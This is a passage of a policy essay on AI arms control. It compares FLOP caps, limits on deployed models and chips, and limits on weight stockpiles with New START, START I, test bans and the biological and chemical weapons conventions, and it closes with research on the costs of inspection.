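Like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP restricts the size of each training run but not the number of runs. Yield was close to what governments cared about, the weapon's destructive power, but outsiders had trouble measuring it. Anyone with access to the chips can easily count FLOP, but the count is only a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

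An explosion is also over in an instant, so inspectors can only establish afterwards that it was too large. A big training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors have a chance to intervene before it ends. Under *Article IV* of MIRI's draft, the international agency may ask for copies of a model during training. It may order a pause if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", even in a run below the cap.

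Because a training run takes a long time, a developer can divide it into several shorter runs, so a FLOP threshold needs a rule for adding up successive runs. A yield threshold for nuclear tests needs no such rule, because ten explosions of 30 kilotons cannot be combined into one of 300 kilotons.

### Learning from small runs

The US has maintained its warheads without exploding a nuclear device since 1992, using computer simulations, data from old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The old data are valuable enough that experts in Losey (2025) warned against new American tests, because other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. Designers can also learn a great deal from small tests. In 1962 a Pentagon panel estimated that monitors would miss explosions below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in one common type of rock, and below 10 to 20 kilotons in loose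 soil. It concluded that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design without being caught.

AI developers could likewise learn from many small training runs. A run of 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of the size at which MIRI would require a report, and is enough to train a model with three billion weights on about 55 billion tokens. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI would leave unmonitored could finish such a run in under 18 hours, or about 500 in a year. A developer could use these runs to compare data and algorithms, then fit a curve to the results to predict how the best combination would perform at a larger size. On this view, a FLOP cap would stop the large experiments, but most of the learning would continue.

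Small training runs alone, however, do not produce a large model. Simulation has maintained the American nuclear arsenal because the warheads already exist, but a developer with a perfect recipe for a 10²⁶ FLOP model still has to perform 10²⁶ FLOP to get the weights. Predictions from small runs can also be wrong because, as Davidson argues, many algorithmic improvements show their full benefit only in large runs.

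This reply doesn't account for the knowledge gained from small training runs, though it is right about the model itself. Better methods found in those runs would weaken the cap faster, so MIRI's draft restricts research on training methods, a restriction that goes well beyond anything in a nuclear test ban.

The knowledge would also matter when a cap ended. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever, of about 58 megatons. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American laboratories were less ready because they had been forbidden even to buy cable, in case it looked like preparation for a test. Developers who kept doing small training runs during a pause would likewise have a big advantage over any who had stopped their research.

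## Deployed and stored weapons under New START

New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, limited how many warheads each country could have ready to launch but let it keep as many as it liked in storage. A limit on AI inference could work the same way. Companies could store any model's weights, but governments would restrict how much anyone ran the model. Governments would have to decide how to measure that use.

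### The three limits

Article II of New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave each country seven years to get down to:

- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not
- 1,550 deployed warheads

A launcher is what a missile is fired from, such as a silo, a truck or a submarine tube. Under New START, a missile and its launcher both counted as *deployed* while the missile was in the launcher. If a crew took the missile out for maintenance, both became *non-deployed*. The owner then had five days to notify the other side, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Bombers equipped for nuclear weapons counted as deployed even with nothing on board, unless they were test aircraft or were in a factory or repair shop.

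The limit of 800 launchers covered both deployed and spare ones, so it restricted how many spares a country could keep. A country with 700 deployed launchers could have only 100 more, including those it used for tests and training. Kristensen's *New START Data* reports that the US reached exactly 800 by converting bombers to non-nuclear use and closing submarine tubes. The US had deployed 660 of the 800.

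### Two ways to count warheads

New START counted the warheads on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The negotiators settled on one as a compromise, partly because bombers are too slow for a surprise attack.

New START did not limit or track warheads that had been removed from missiles. It also did not cap spare missiles, although they had to carry serial numbers and stay at listed sites. New Paradigms Forum's *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, written by a critic of the treaty, objects that a country could own as many missiles as it wished, but the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) argues that spare missiles matter less when launchers are limited. The two countries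 had also agreed to ban systems for rapidly reloading launchers.

START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, calculated warhead totals from the number of launchers instead of counting the warheads themselves. As the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains, the two sides counted launchers, assumed that each held a missile, and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for that type of missile, usually the most it had carried in a test. If a country had 400 missiles of a type tested with three warheads but loaded only one on each, the total would normally be 1,200 under START I and 400 under New START.

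Under START I, an empty silo counted as if it held a missile until its owner dug it out to a depth of eight metres or blew it up to a depth of six. By 2008 the US had emptied 100 silos without destroying them, and all of them still counted. For some types of missile, a country could reduce the number of warheads counted by removing some. But under Article III of the US State Department's *START Treaty*, if it removed more than two per missile, it also had to destroy the platform that had held them and fit a new one. This made it harder to put the warheads back.

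New START counted the warheads a country's missiles were actually carrying, whereas START I had counted roughly how many they could carry. The newer method was more accurate but needed more inspection. Ten times a year, each side could pick one missile or three bombers at random and compare the load with what the other side had declared.

### A worked example

*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox 2026) gives estimates of American forces just before the treaty expired. The table compares those estimates with what New START would have counted.

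| Force | New START count | On missiles or at bomber bases | Total available | Time to load the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 970 | 1,920 | About six months |
| Bombers | 43 | 300 | 780 | A few weeks |
| Total | 1,413 | 1,670 | 3,500 | |

The US was well below the limit of 1,550 by the treaty's count, but above it if we include the weapons stored at bomber bases. It could have moved another 480 weapons to those bases without changing the treaty's count, since the treaty counts each of the 43 bombers as one warhead no matter how many weapons are stored at the bases.

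A second post by the same critic, New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, argues that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, described the new limit as 30 percent lower than that of the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had allowed between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. But under the Moscow Treaty the US had also counted the weapons at its bomber bases. Counted that way, it still had 1,670 warheads in early 2026, barely below the old range, so the critic was right that the 30 percent figure exaggerated the cut.

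### Why launchers were worth counting

Countries can store warheads in bunkers, out of view of satellites, but silos and missile submarines are hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* suggests that countries could use satellites to count each other's launchers and bombers even without inspectors on the ground.

Launchers are also expensive and slow to build. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that expanding US forces to the START I limits would cost $88 billion to $439 billion, not including the warheads (Breaking Defense, 2020). The cheaper approach was to put more warheads on each missile and bomber, and the more expensive one was to buy more missiles, submarines and bombers (Arms Control Association, *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension*).

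*Uploading* means putting stored warheads back on existing missiles. Bombers are the quickest to rearm, because crews can load weapons already at the base within days or weeks. Submarines have to return to port in turn. Their missiles carry four or five warheads on average and have room for eight. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that the US would fill them, because a crew that wanted to fire only a few warheads would then have to fire eight. It estimates that 800 to 900 warheads could be added in theory, but considers 400 to 500 more realistic. Uploading the land-based missiles would take years because the US lacks the workers and facilities to do it faster.

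New START limited launchers, so neither country could use its whole reserve of warheads at once. The treaty's inspections also gave each country a chance to notice if the other began loading stored warheads onto its missiles. The reserve was legal, so a country could prepare for the end of the treaty without breaking it.

### After the treaty

Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, ending inspections and data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits. The US government later judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

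In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the US did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. "If it expires, it expires," he told The New York Times in January, according to The Moscow Times (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months. Lewis thought that without inspections or agreed definitions, either side could do more or less what it wanted. He would not have been surprised if American submarines began leaving port with more warheads, which Russia would have no way of knowing.

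In July the Russian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the US had confirmed it was ready to upload warheads and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons, but was not yet talking about an increase (Vesti, *Гатилов: СНВ-3 не был продлен в феврале из-за позиции Вашингтона*, 2026). When the six months were up in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. The Kremlin complained in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). According to a Russian state media article, Putin, Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*,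 2026).

Knox estimates that if both countries uploaded as many stored warheads as possible, the US could deploy 3,500 and Russia about 2,800 without building any new ones.

### Models that companies keep for themselves

The simplest way to apply New START's categories to AI is to treat models that a company serves to customers as deployed, weights in storage as non-deployed, and the chips that run the models as launchers. A company with three public models and twenty old ones on disk would then have three deployed models.

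The scheme fails when a company uses its best model only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer think these models can be released safely. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others question whether to train new ones at all.

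Unlike stored weapons, these unreleased models are in use. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models. A count of public models would include none of these models. A limit based on that count might even encourage secrecy, because a company could comply by not releasing its strongest model while its own researchers kept using it.

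The companies' responses to Mills differ on this point. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which would not affect a model it never releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It also said it may slow down or hold back, even at a cost. Its spokesperson added that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

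New START counts a missile in a silo as deployed whatever its owner intends to do with it. Similarly, a model could count as deployed whenever its weights are loaded on chips that can run it, whether customers use it or the developer runs it internally.

Companies would probably ask for an exception for testing, since they have to run a new model to learn whether it is safe. New START had such an exception but kept it small. Test launchers did not count as deployed, but they counted towards the limit of 800, and each country could have no more than ten test bombers. An AI agreement could set aside a fixed number of chips for tests. Otherwise, a company could exempt almost any internal use by calling it a test.

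### Loading a model

Uploading warheads takes days at the fastest and years at the slowest, but loading a stored model can take minutes. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or two terabytes in all. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 32 of them can hold the model with some room to spare. These would typically be in four servers with eight chips each. If each server reads its quarter of the weights from its own drives at five gigabytes a second, loading takes

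500 gigabytes ÷ 5 gigabytes per second = 100 seconds.

Even if the drives were a hundred times slower, the model would be running in under three hours. A company that had never served the model before would need longer to set up and check its software, but it could do this in advance.

Data centres can switch models quickly, which undermines the New START method of counting actual loads. Inspectors who checked a missile in March could be fairly confident that its submarine was carrying much the same load in April. But a data centre could run a permitted model during an inspection and a forbidden one an hour after the inspectors left.

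START I's method suits AI better, because it counts what a launcher could carry. Say a company has 50,000 H100s and its strongest model is the one above. Inspectors might find 400 copies of that model running on 12,800 chips, with smaller models on the rest. Since the company could switch the other chips over the same day, an attribution rule would count

50,000 ÷ 32 ≈ 1,560 copies.

Like START I's count of empty silos, this overstates what is deployed. A company that mostly runs a small, harmless model would use up its allowance as though every chip ran its most dangerous model. Under START I, a country could lower its count by destroying the old warhead platform. A company has no obvious equivalent, unless it deletes the stronger model and can prove that it kept no copy.

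### Models, copies or chips

A limit on the number of models would be the easiest to write but would restrict very little. A company could run one permitted model on a thousand chips or a million, and it would still count as one. Governments would also have to decide whether each round of post-training creates a new model. A list of models that nobody may run could still be useful, but it would ban particular models without limiting how much inference companies run.

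Copies are closer to warheads, since two copies can do about twice as much work as one. However, a company can start or stop a copy in minutes, so inspectors would depend on the company's records to know how many copies had been running between visits. One loaded copy also usually answers many users at once, and a company under a limit on copies would give each copy more to do.

That leaves chips, which, like launchers, are physical objects that cost a lot and take time to make. No company can run a model without them. The limit should measure computing power instead of the number of chips, because otherwise companies would replace old chips with faster ones. MIRI's draft treaty does this by setting its threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s. The limit should also include idle chips, for the same reason that New START included empty launchers. The reason is stronger for AI, because an idle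 chip can be running a model within minutes.

START I required that launchers be unable to fire a different type of missile without conversion, but the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. A cap on chips therefore limits training and inference together. To limit inference alone, governments would have to count the hours that chips spend on each kind of work, using something like the logs that Dean and Larsen propose. They would again rely on records of use, with the total number of chips as a check on how much a company could hide.

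## Why model weights do not behave like a stockpile

New START did not count stored warheads, but other agreements limit what a state may keep. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each country up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, and the 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran up to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Limiting how many copies of a dangerous AI model a country may hold, or agreeing to destroy every copy, would not work well, because model weights are a computer file and lack most of the properties that make a stock of weapons worth limiting.

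### What a stockpile limit assumes

A stockpile limit is most useful when five things are true of the weapon:

- Inspectors can count or weigh it.
- The stock shrinks as its owner uses it or as it decays.
- Replacing it takes a lot of money or time.
- Inspectors can confirm its destruction.
- An owner who gives some away has less left.

Sarin fits all five. Inspectors can weigh it, an attack uses it up, and what remains slowly degrades. Making more requires a chemical plant. Inspectors can watch an incinerator burn it, and a state that ships 100 kilograms to an ally has 100 kilograms less. Nuclear warheads fit too. Many of them also decay in a sense, because they contain tritium, a radioactive gas. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so the owner has to replenish it.

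### Copying a terabyte

Suppose a model has 500 billion weights at two bytes each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Many data centres have network links that carry 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second, so sending the model to another data centre takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 10,000 H100 chips needed about four months to produce the first copy. The second copy takes roughly a 13,000th of that time and no AI chips at all. Weights are expensive to replace only if every copy is gone.

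Suppose a treaty made a country cut its copies of a model's weights from a thousand to one. If every recipient passed the file on as soon as it arrived, the number of copies would double every 13 minutes, and the country would have more than a thousand again in under two and a half hours. But it would have little need to replace them, because a company can load any number of chips from one stored file. A thousand files are about as useful as one file and a backup.

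Inspectors would also have trouble deciding which files to count. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the file at 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per weight, or 1.4 terabytes after rounding each weight to four bits. The two files have few bytes in common, but the model would give similar answers when run from either. A short round of further training would produce a third file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates trained models as hard for outsiders to detect and hard to measure.

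Using a model does not use up its weights. Chips only read the weights during inference, so the billionth answer comes from the same file as the first. A cap on a sarin stockpile limits how many people it could kill, but a cap on copies of a model would not limit how much work the model can do, because the owner of one permitted copy can run it on as many chips as they have.

It is almost impossible to confirm that a model has been destroyed. A company could delete the file in front of inspectors, who could first check its digital fingerprint to make sure it was the right model, but they would still not know whether another copy lay on a drive in somebody's desk.

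An owner who gives away a copy of a model loses only the monopoly on it. That loss matters to a company that sells access, and it is the main commercial reason why few organizations still hold the strongest models. But a government that wants to arm an ally has no such reason to withhold a model. Theft also leaves the owner's copy in place, so the owner may never notice it.

### Germs, designs and cyber tools

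Of the weapons that treaties already cover, biological agents most resemble model weights. A few kilograms of anthrax bacteria could cause as many casualties as hundreds or thousands of tons of chemical agent, according to *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, a 1993 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A small hidden facility could grow a militarily significant amount within days.

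A stock of bacteria can multiply much as copies of a file do. If a bacterium divides every half hour and has enough nutrients, one milligram grows to more than eight kilograms in 23 doublings, which take less than 12 hours. Real production is slower, but a state that complied with a one-gram cap could still far exceed it within a week.

This is one reason why the Biological Weapons Convention sets no quantity limits and judges agents by their purpose. Another reason is that the negotiators, as OTA notes, thought it politically impossible to get support for on-site inspections, and a numerical cap would have been of little use without them.

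Ricin and saxitoxin are toxins that come from living things but do not reproduce. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover them, and the chemical convention counts them towards its one-tonne limit. No treaty sets a similar limit for anthrax, which does reproduce.

Some governments did want numerical thresholds when members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) negotiated a protocol on checking compliance in the 1990s. UNODA lists a Ukrainian working paper from those talks on "threshold quantities". The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* has a section on thresholds, but the section's title is in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording not yet agreed. The talks collapsed in 2001. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, finds that the members still have no agreed definition of verification. The signs of a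 breach that Revill lists, such as unduly secretive laboratories or clandestine purchases of equipment, have little to do with amounts.

Comparing model weights to germs makes germs look easier to use than they are. The US Office of Technology Assessment stresses that a state has to protect its own workers and that delivering an agent reliably is difficult. A copy of a model is exact and ready to load, but it needs a computer to run on and cannot spread through a population by itself as a germ can.

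Governments control a bomb design by keeping it secret, and have never tried to limit the number of copies. Scher and colleagues cite American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent for controlling AI research. Secrecy sometimes fails, as it did when the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s, a case Sastry and colleagues recount.

A leaked bomb design does limited damage because whoever has it must still get the uranium or plutonium. Model weights already contain the results of training, the expensive step, so someone with moderate expertise who obtains them can skip it. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to this. If training is like enrichment, stealing weights is like stealing enriched uranium, except that the owner still has the weights afterwards. Weights therefore have to be kept secret more reliably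 than bomb designs were.

Cyber tools, like model weights, are software, and no agreement limits how many a state may have. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, added controls on the transfer of certain hacking software. The UN's voluntary norms of 2015 discourage states from using cyber tools to damage one another's critical infrastructure.

One leak shows why numerical limits would not help. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that apparently came from the US National Security Agency. Within a month, attackers had used one of them, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry attack, which infected more than 200,000 computers around the world. The agency still had its copy, but others could now use the tool too. EternalBlue depended on a single flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already patched, so it became less useful as people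 installed the patch. No single patch could make a model with general abilities less useful in this way.

### Acting before the model exists

Arms control has often worked by helping states get rid of excess weapons they had already built. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Governments can't rely on this approach with model weights because nobody could confirm that every copy had been deleted.

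This is the strongest argument for MIRI's view that a limit must take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues add that a model could be dangerous even if nobody used it in an attack. If it could do much of the work of AI research, it could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. Because nobody can predict which training run will produce such a model, Scher and colleagues would set the cap low.

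A low cap will also forbid some harmless models, but governments can correct that mistake later by raising the cap. If a high cap allows a dangerous model, they cannot undo the mistake by recalling its weights. How much this difference matters depends on how likely a dangerous model is, not on the details of any treaty, and people disagree widely about that likelihood.

Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone would not be enough. A copy of a model can run on so few chips that regulators would struggle to find it. The harm may also not depend on how much a model is used, since designing a new pathogen just once could be enough to cause serious damage.

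### Counting chips instead

A limit on training does not restrict models that already exist. To restrict those, governments would have to control the chips that run them. The table shows whether chips and three other things meet the five assumptions.

| Assumption | Sarin | Anthrax culture | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count it | Yes | Yes, but the amount soon changes | Not reliably | Yes |
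| Use or decay shrinks the stock | Yes | Yes, but it regrows | No | Slowly, through wear |
| Replacement is costly | Yes | No | No, while one copy survives | Yes |
| Inspectors can confirm destruction | Yes | Only of samples they see | Only of copies they see | Yes, with production records |
| Giving some away leaves less | Yes | Barely | No | Yes |

Chips pass four of the tests and partly pass the remaining one. Sastry and colleagues also point out that only one user at a time can use a given piece of a chip's capacity. Each of the specialised goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. But chips are harder to detect at a border than uranium because they are not radioactive. The supply may also be spreading to more companies. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*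 (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on Huawei's systems, so a count that covered only Nvidia's chips would miss some of the capacity.

As in the earlier example of 50,000 H100s, the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can run, however many weight files exist. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills the memory of 70 H100s. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* gives about the same figure for K3, the model's predecessor. At four bits per weight, the same chips could hold nearly four times as many copies.

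Researchers disagree about whether limits on AI could be verified. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", partly because weights can be copied instantly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a more hopeful analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks the difficulties might be reduced to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods early. Both can be right, since the first argument is strongest for weights and the second is about hardware.

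### Guarded weights, costly hardware and obsolete models

A company might object that this treats its weights as unguarded. Frontier developers do guard their weights, and the large size of the files makes them slower to steal. The small service described earlier, with a million users, sends out about 20 gigabytes of text a day. If its data centre capped outgoing data at that amount, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need 50 days to extract one terabyte, though an employee copying the same data to a drive might need only an afternoon.

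Good security limits how many parties hold the weights, which makes every other control easier. But a treaty also has to protect other countries from the owner, which security against theft doesn't do. The measures that keep spies away from a company's weights also keep out foreign inspectors.

The cost of hardware is a better objection. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what happens if more of a model's performance comes from long computation on each task. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. Stolen weights are then worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the computation behind most of the model's performance.

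This makes chips more important as a point of control, but it gives less protection against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord notes that, with enough inference, more models could supply information for making chemical or biological weapons. The hardware is also within reach. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 70 chips for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $2.2 million. The four-bit version fits on 18 chips, which would cost about $560,000.

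Finally, models go out of date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the overall score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 only 64 days after that model came out. Weights stolen at Fable 5.1's launch would have been comparable, about two months later, to a model anyone could download, so in that sense a stock of weights decays faster than tritium.

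Model weights lose value only relative to newer models. An old model can still do whatever it could do when it was finished, and it becomes less dangerous only if defences improve. If governments stopped training, the best existing weights would stay the best, and a hidden copy would keep its value for as long as the halt lasted.

### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, none of the assumptions behind a stockpile limit hold. People can download Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The four-bit version would take about 31 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Nobody can list everyone who has a copy, and Moonshot could not recall the model.

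Open models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar gaps at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. In September, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months.

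The gap varies with the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer delay in hacking skills, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on one test of command-line work, but loses by 38.1 to 68.1 on a scientific version. These comparisons leave out the models that companies keep for themselves, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

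If training had halted in December 2026, anyone with enough chips could therefore still have run a model about three months behind the public frontier. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just too little for the four-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the draft measures clusters by computing power, and Nvidia's H200 has the same computing power as an H100 with 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a cluster of 16 H200s would also be unmonitored and could easily hold the model.

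Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights for each token, so a token takes about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for 16 chips, the cluster could generate about 76,000 tokens a second. Inference is usually much slower because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory. Even at a tenth of that speed, the cluster would generate about 650 million tokens a day, or 1.3 million replies of 500 tokens. The draft deliberately permits this so that people can keep using existing models. To restrict inference on open models, governments would need a far lower threshold and have to inspect many more computers.

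Governments could also act just before a release, which is the last time anyone knows who has the weights. A ban on publishing weights would work like the ban on transferring blinding lasers, and developers could still train and run their own models. But it would also take away models that people rely on. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

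## What inspectors can tell apart

Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a limit on training or inference they must also know what the chips are doing. In earlier treaties, negotiators often based limits on differences that inspectors or satellites could see. New START capped launchers, which satellites can count, but did not limit stored warheads. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on seismometers. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the US and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors did not have to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

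Inspectors may not get to check even a visible difference, because getting close enough to see it may also let them see things a government wants to hide. Governments have refused inspections for that reason.

### The price of letting inspectors in

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely cut their arms together because a government that opens its bases and factories to inspection may also show its rival how to attack it. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that cut back together could have kept the same balance of power for less money. Their failure to do so is usually put down to fear of cheating, but a government can prove its honesty by letting the other side look.

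They set this out in a bargaining model in which one state could secretly build a weapon and another watches it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise as long as

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, G is the weapon's value to the state, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value of the agreement, which the state loses if the other side finds out about the effort. The other side always finds out if the effort succeeds, and finds out with probability τ if it fails.

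Suppose S is 10, G is 100 and k is 1. If λ is 5 percent, the watching state must be able to detect at least 37 percent of failed efforts to deter cheating. If λ is 8 percent, the minimum rises to 67 percent. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

More access raises τ, but it also raises what the watching state could gain by attacking. Beyond some level of access, that state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more access than that, no agreement is possible. Spies and satellites avoid this problem because they don't need the other state's permission, but they have to be good enough to deter cheating without that access.

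Coe and Vaynman compared the model with three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the US invaded in 2003.

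Between the world wars, the British Admiralty thought it could count foreign ships and learn the size of their guns without inspections. It opposed inspections of war material because they would have revealed that Britain's own stocks were dangerously low. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, since a factory could switch from making civilian aircraft to making bombers. The great powers therefore limited large warships but not armies or air forces.

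Negotiators can limit how much an inspection exposes, as they did in the INF talks. In the early 1980s the US proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access to missile production. They used a sensor at the factory to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without learning the design of the permitted ones.

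Officials who dislike an agreement can always cite secrecy, so their stated worries are imperfect evidence. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The Iraqi evidence is stronger, because captured recordings show Saddam Hussein and his officials discussing the danger in private.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

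Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked which technologies make this problem worst, and looked at two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions, judging by how they look, how people make and deploy them, and how fast one can become the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more, because it sits next to many other secrets.

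They tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in modern times. This gave 24 technologies and 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time. They rated each case high or low on both properties and compared the ratings with the history of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
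| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany worried in 1967 that inspections would let the Soviets spy on its nuclear industry, but it also saw that inspections would show them it was not building a bomb.

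Weapons that attack satellites were harder to limit. When the superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The US could not find a way to prove it would never use the shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much.

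The two studies explain differently why Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles through SALT I in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. The later study points out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch pads. By 1971 the missiles had moved into silos, and analysts could tell them from space rockets. Better satellites and the move to silos probably both helped. If the move to silos mattered, governments can make a technology easier to verify by physically separating its uses.

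Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the worst category, and suggest that governments regulate what states do with it instead of what they possess. This prediction is not one of their results, because AI is not among the 24 technologies they rated. The ratings also depend on judgement, and two of the four groups contain five cases or fewer.

The prediction concerns the difference between military and civilian AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so it does not depend on that difference. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A ban on producing fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the plants that produce it are few, large and slow. But inspectors enforcing a limit on training would still have to tell training from inference, and inspecting data centres could expose trade secrets and customers'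 data.

### Who does the inspecting

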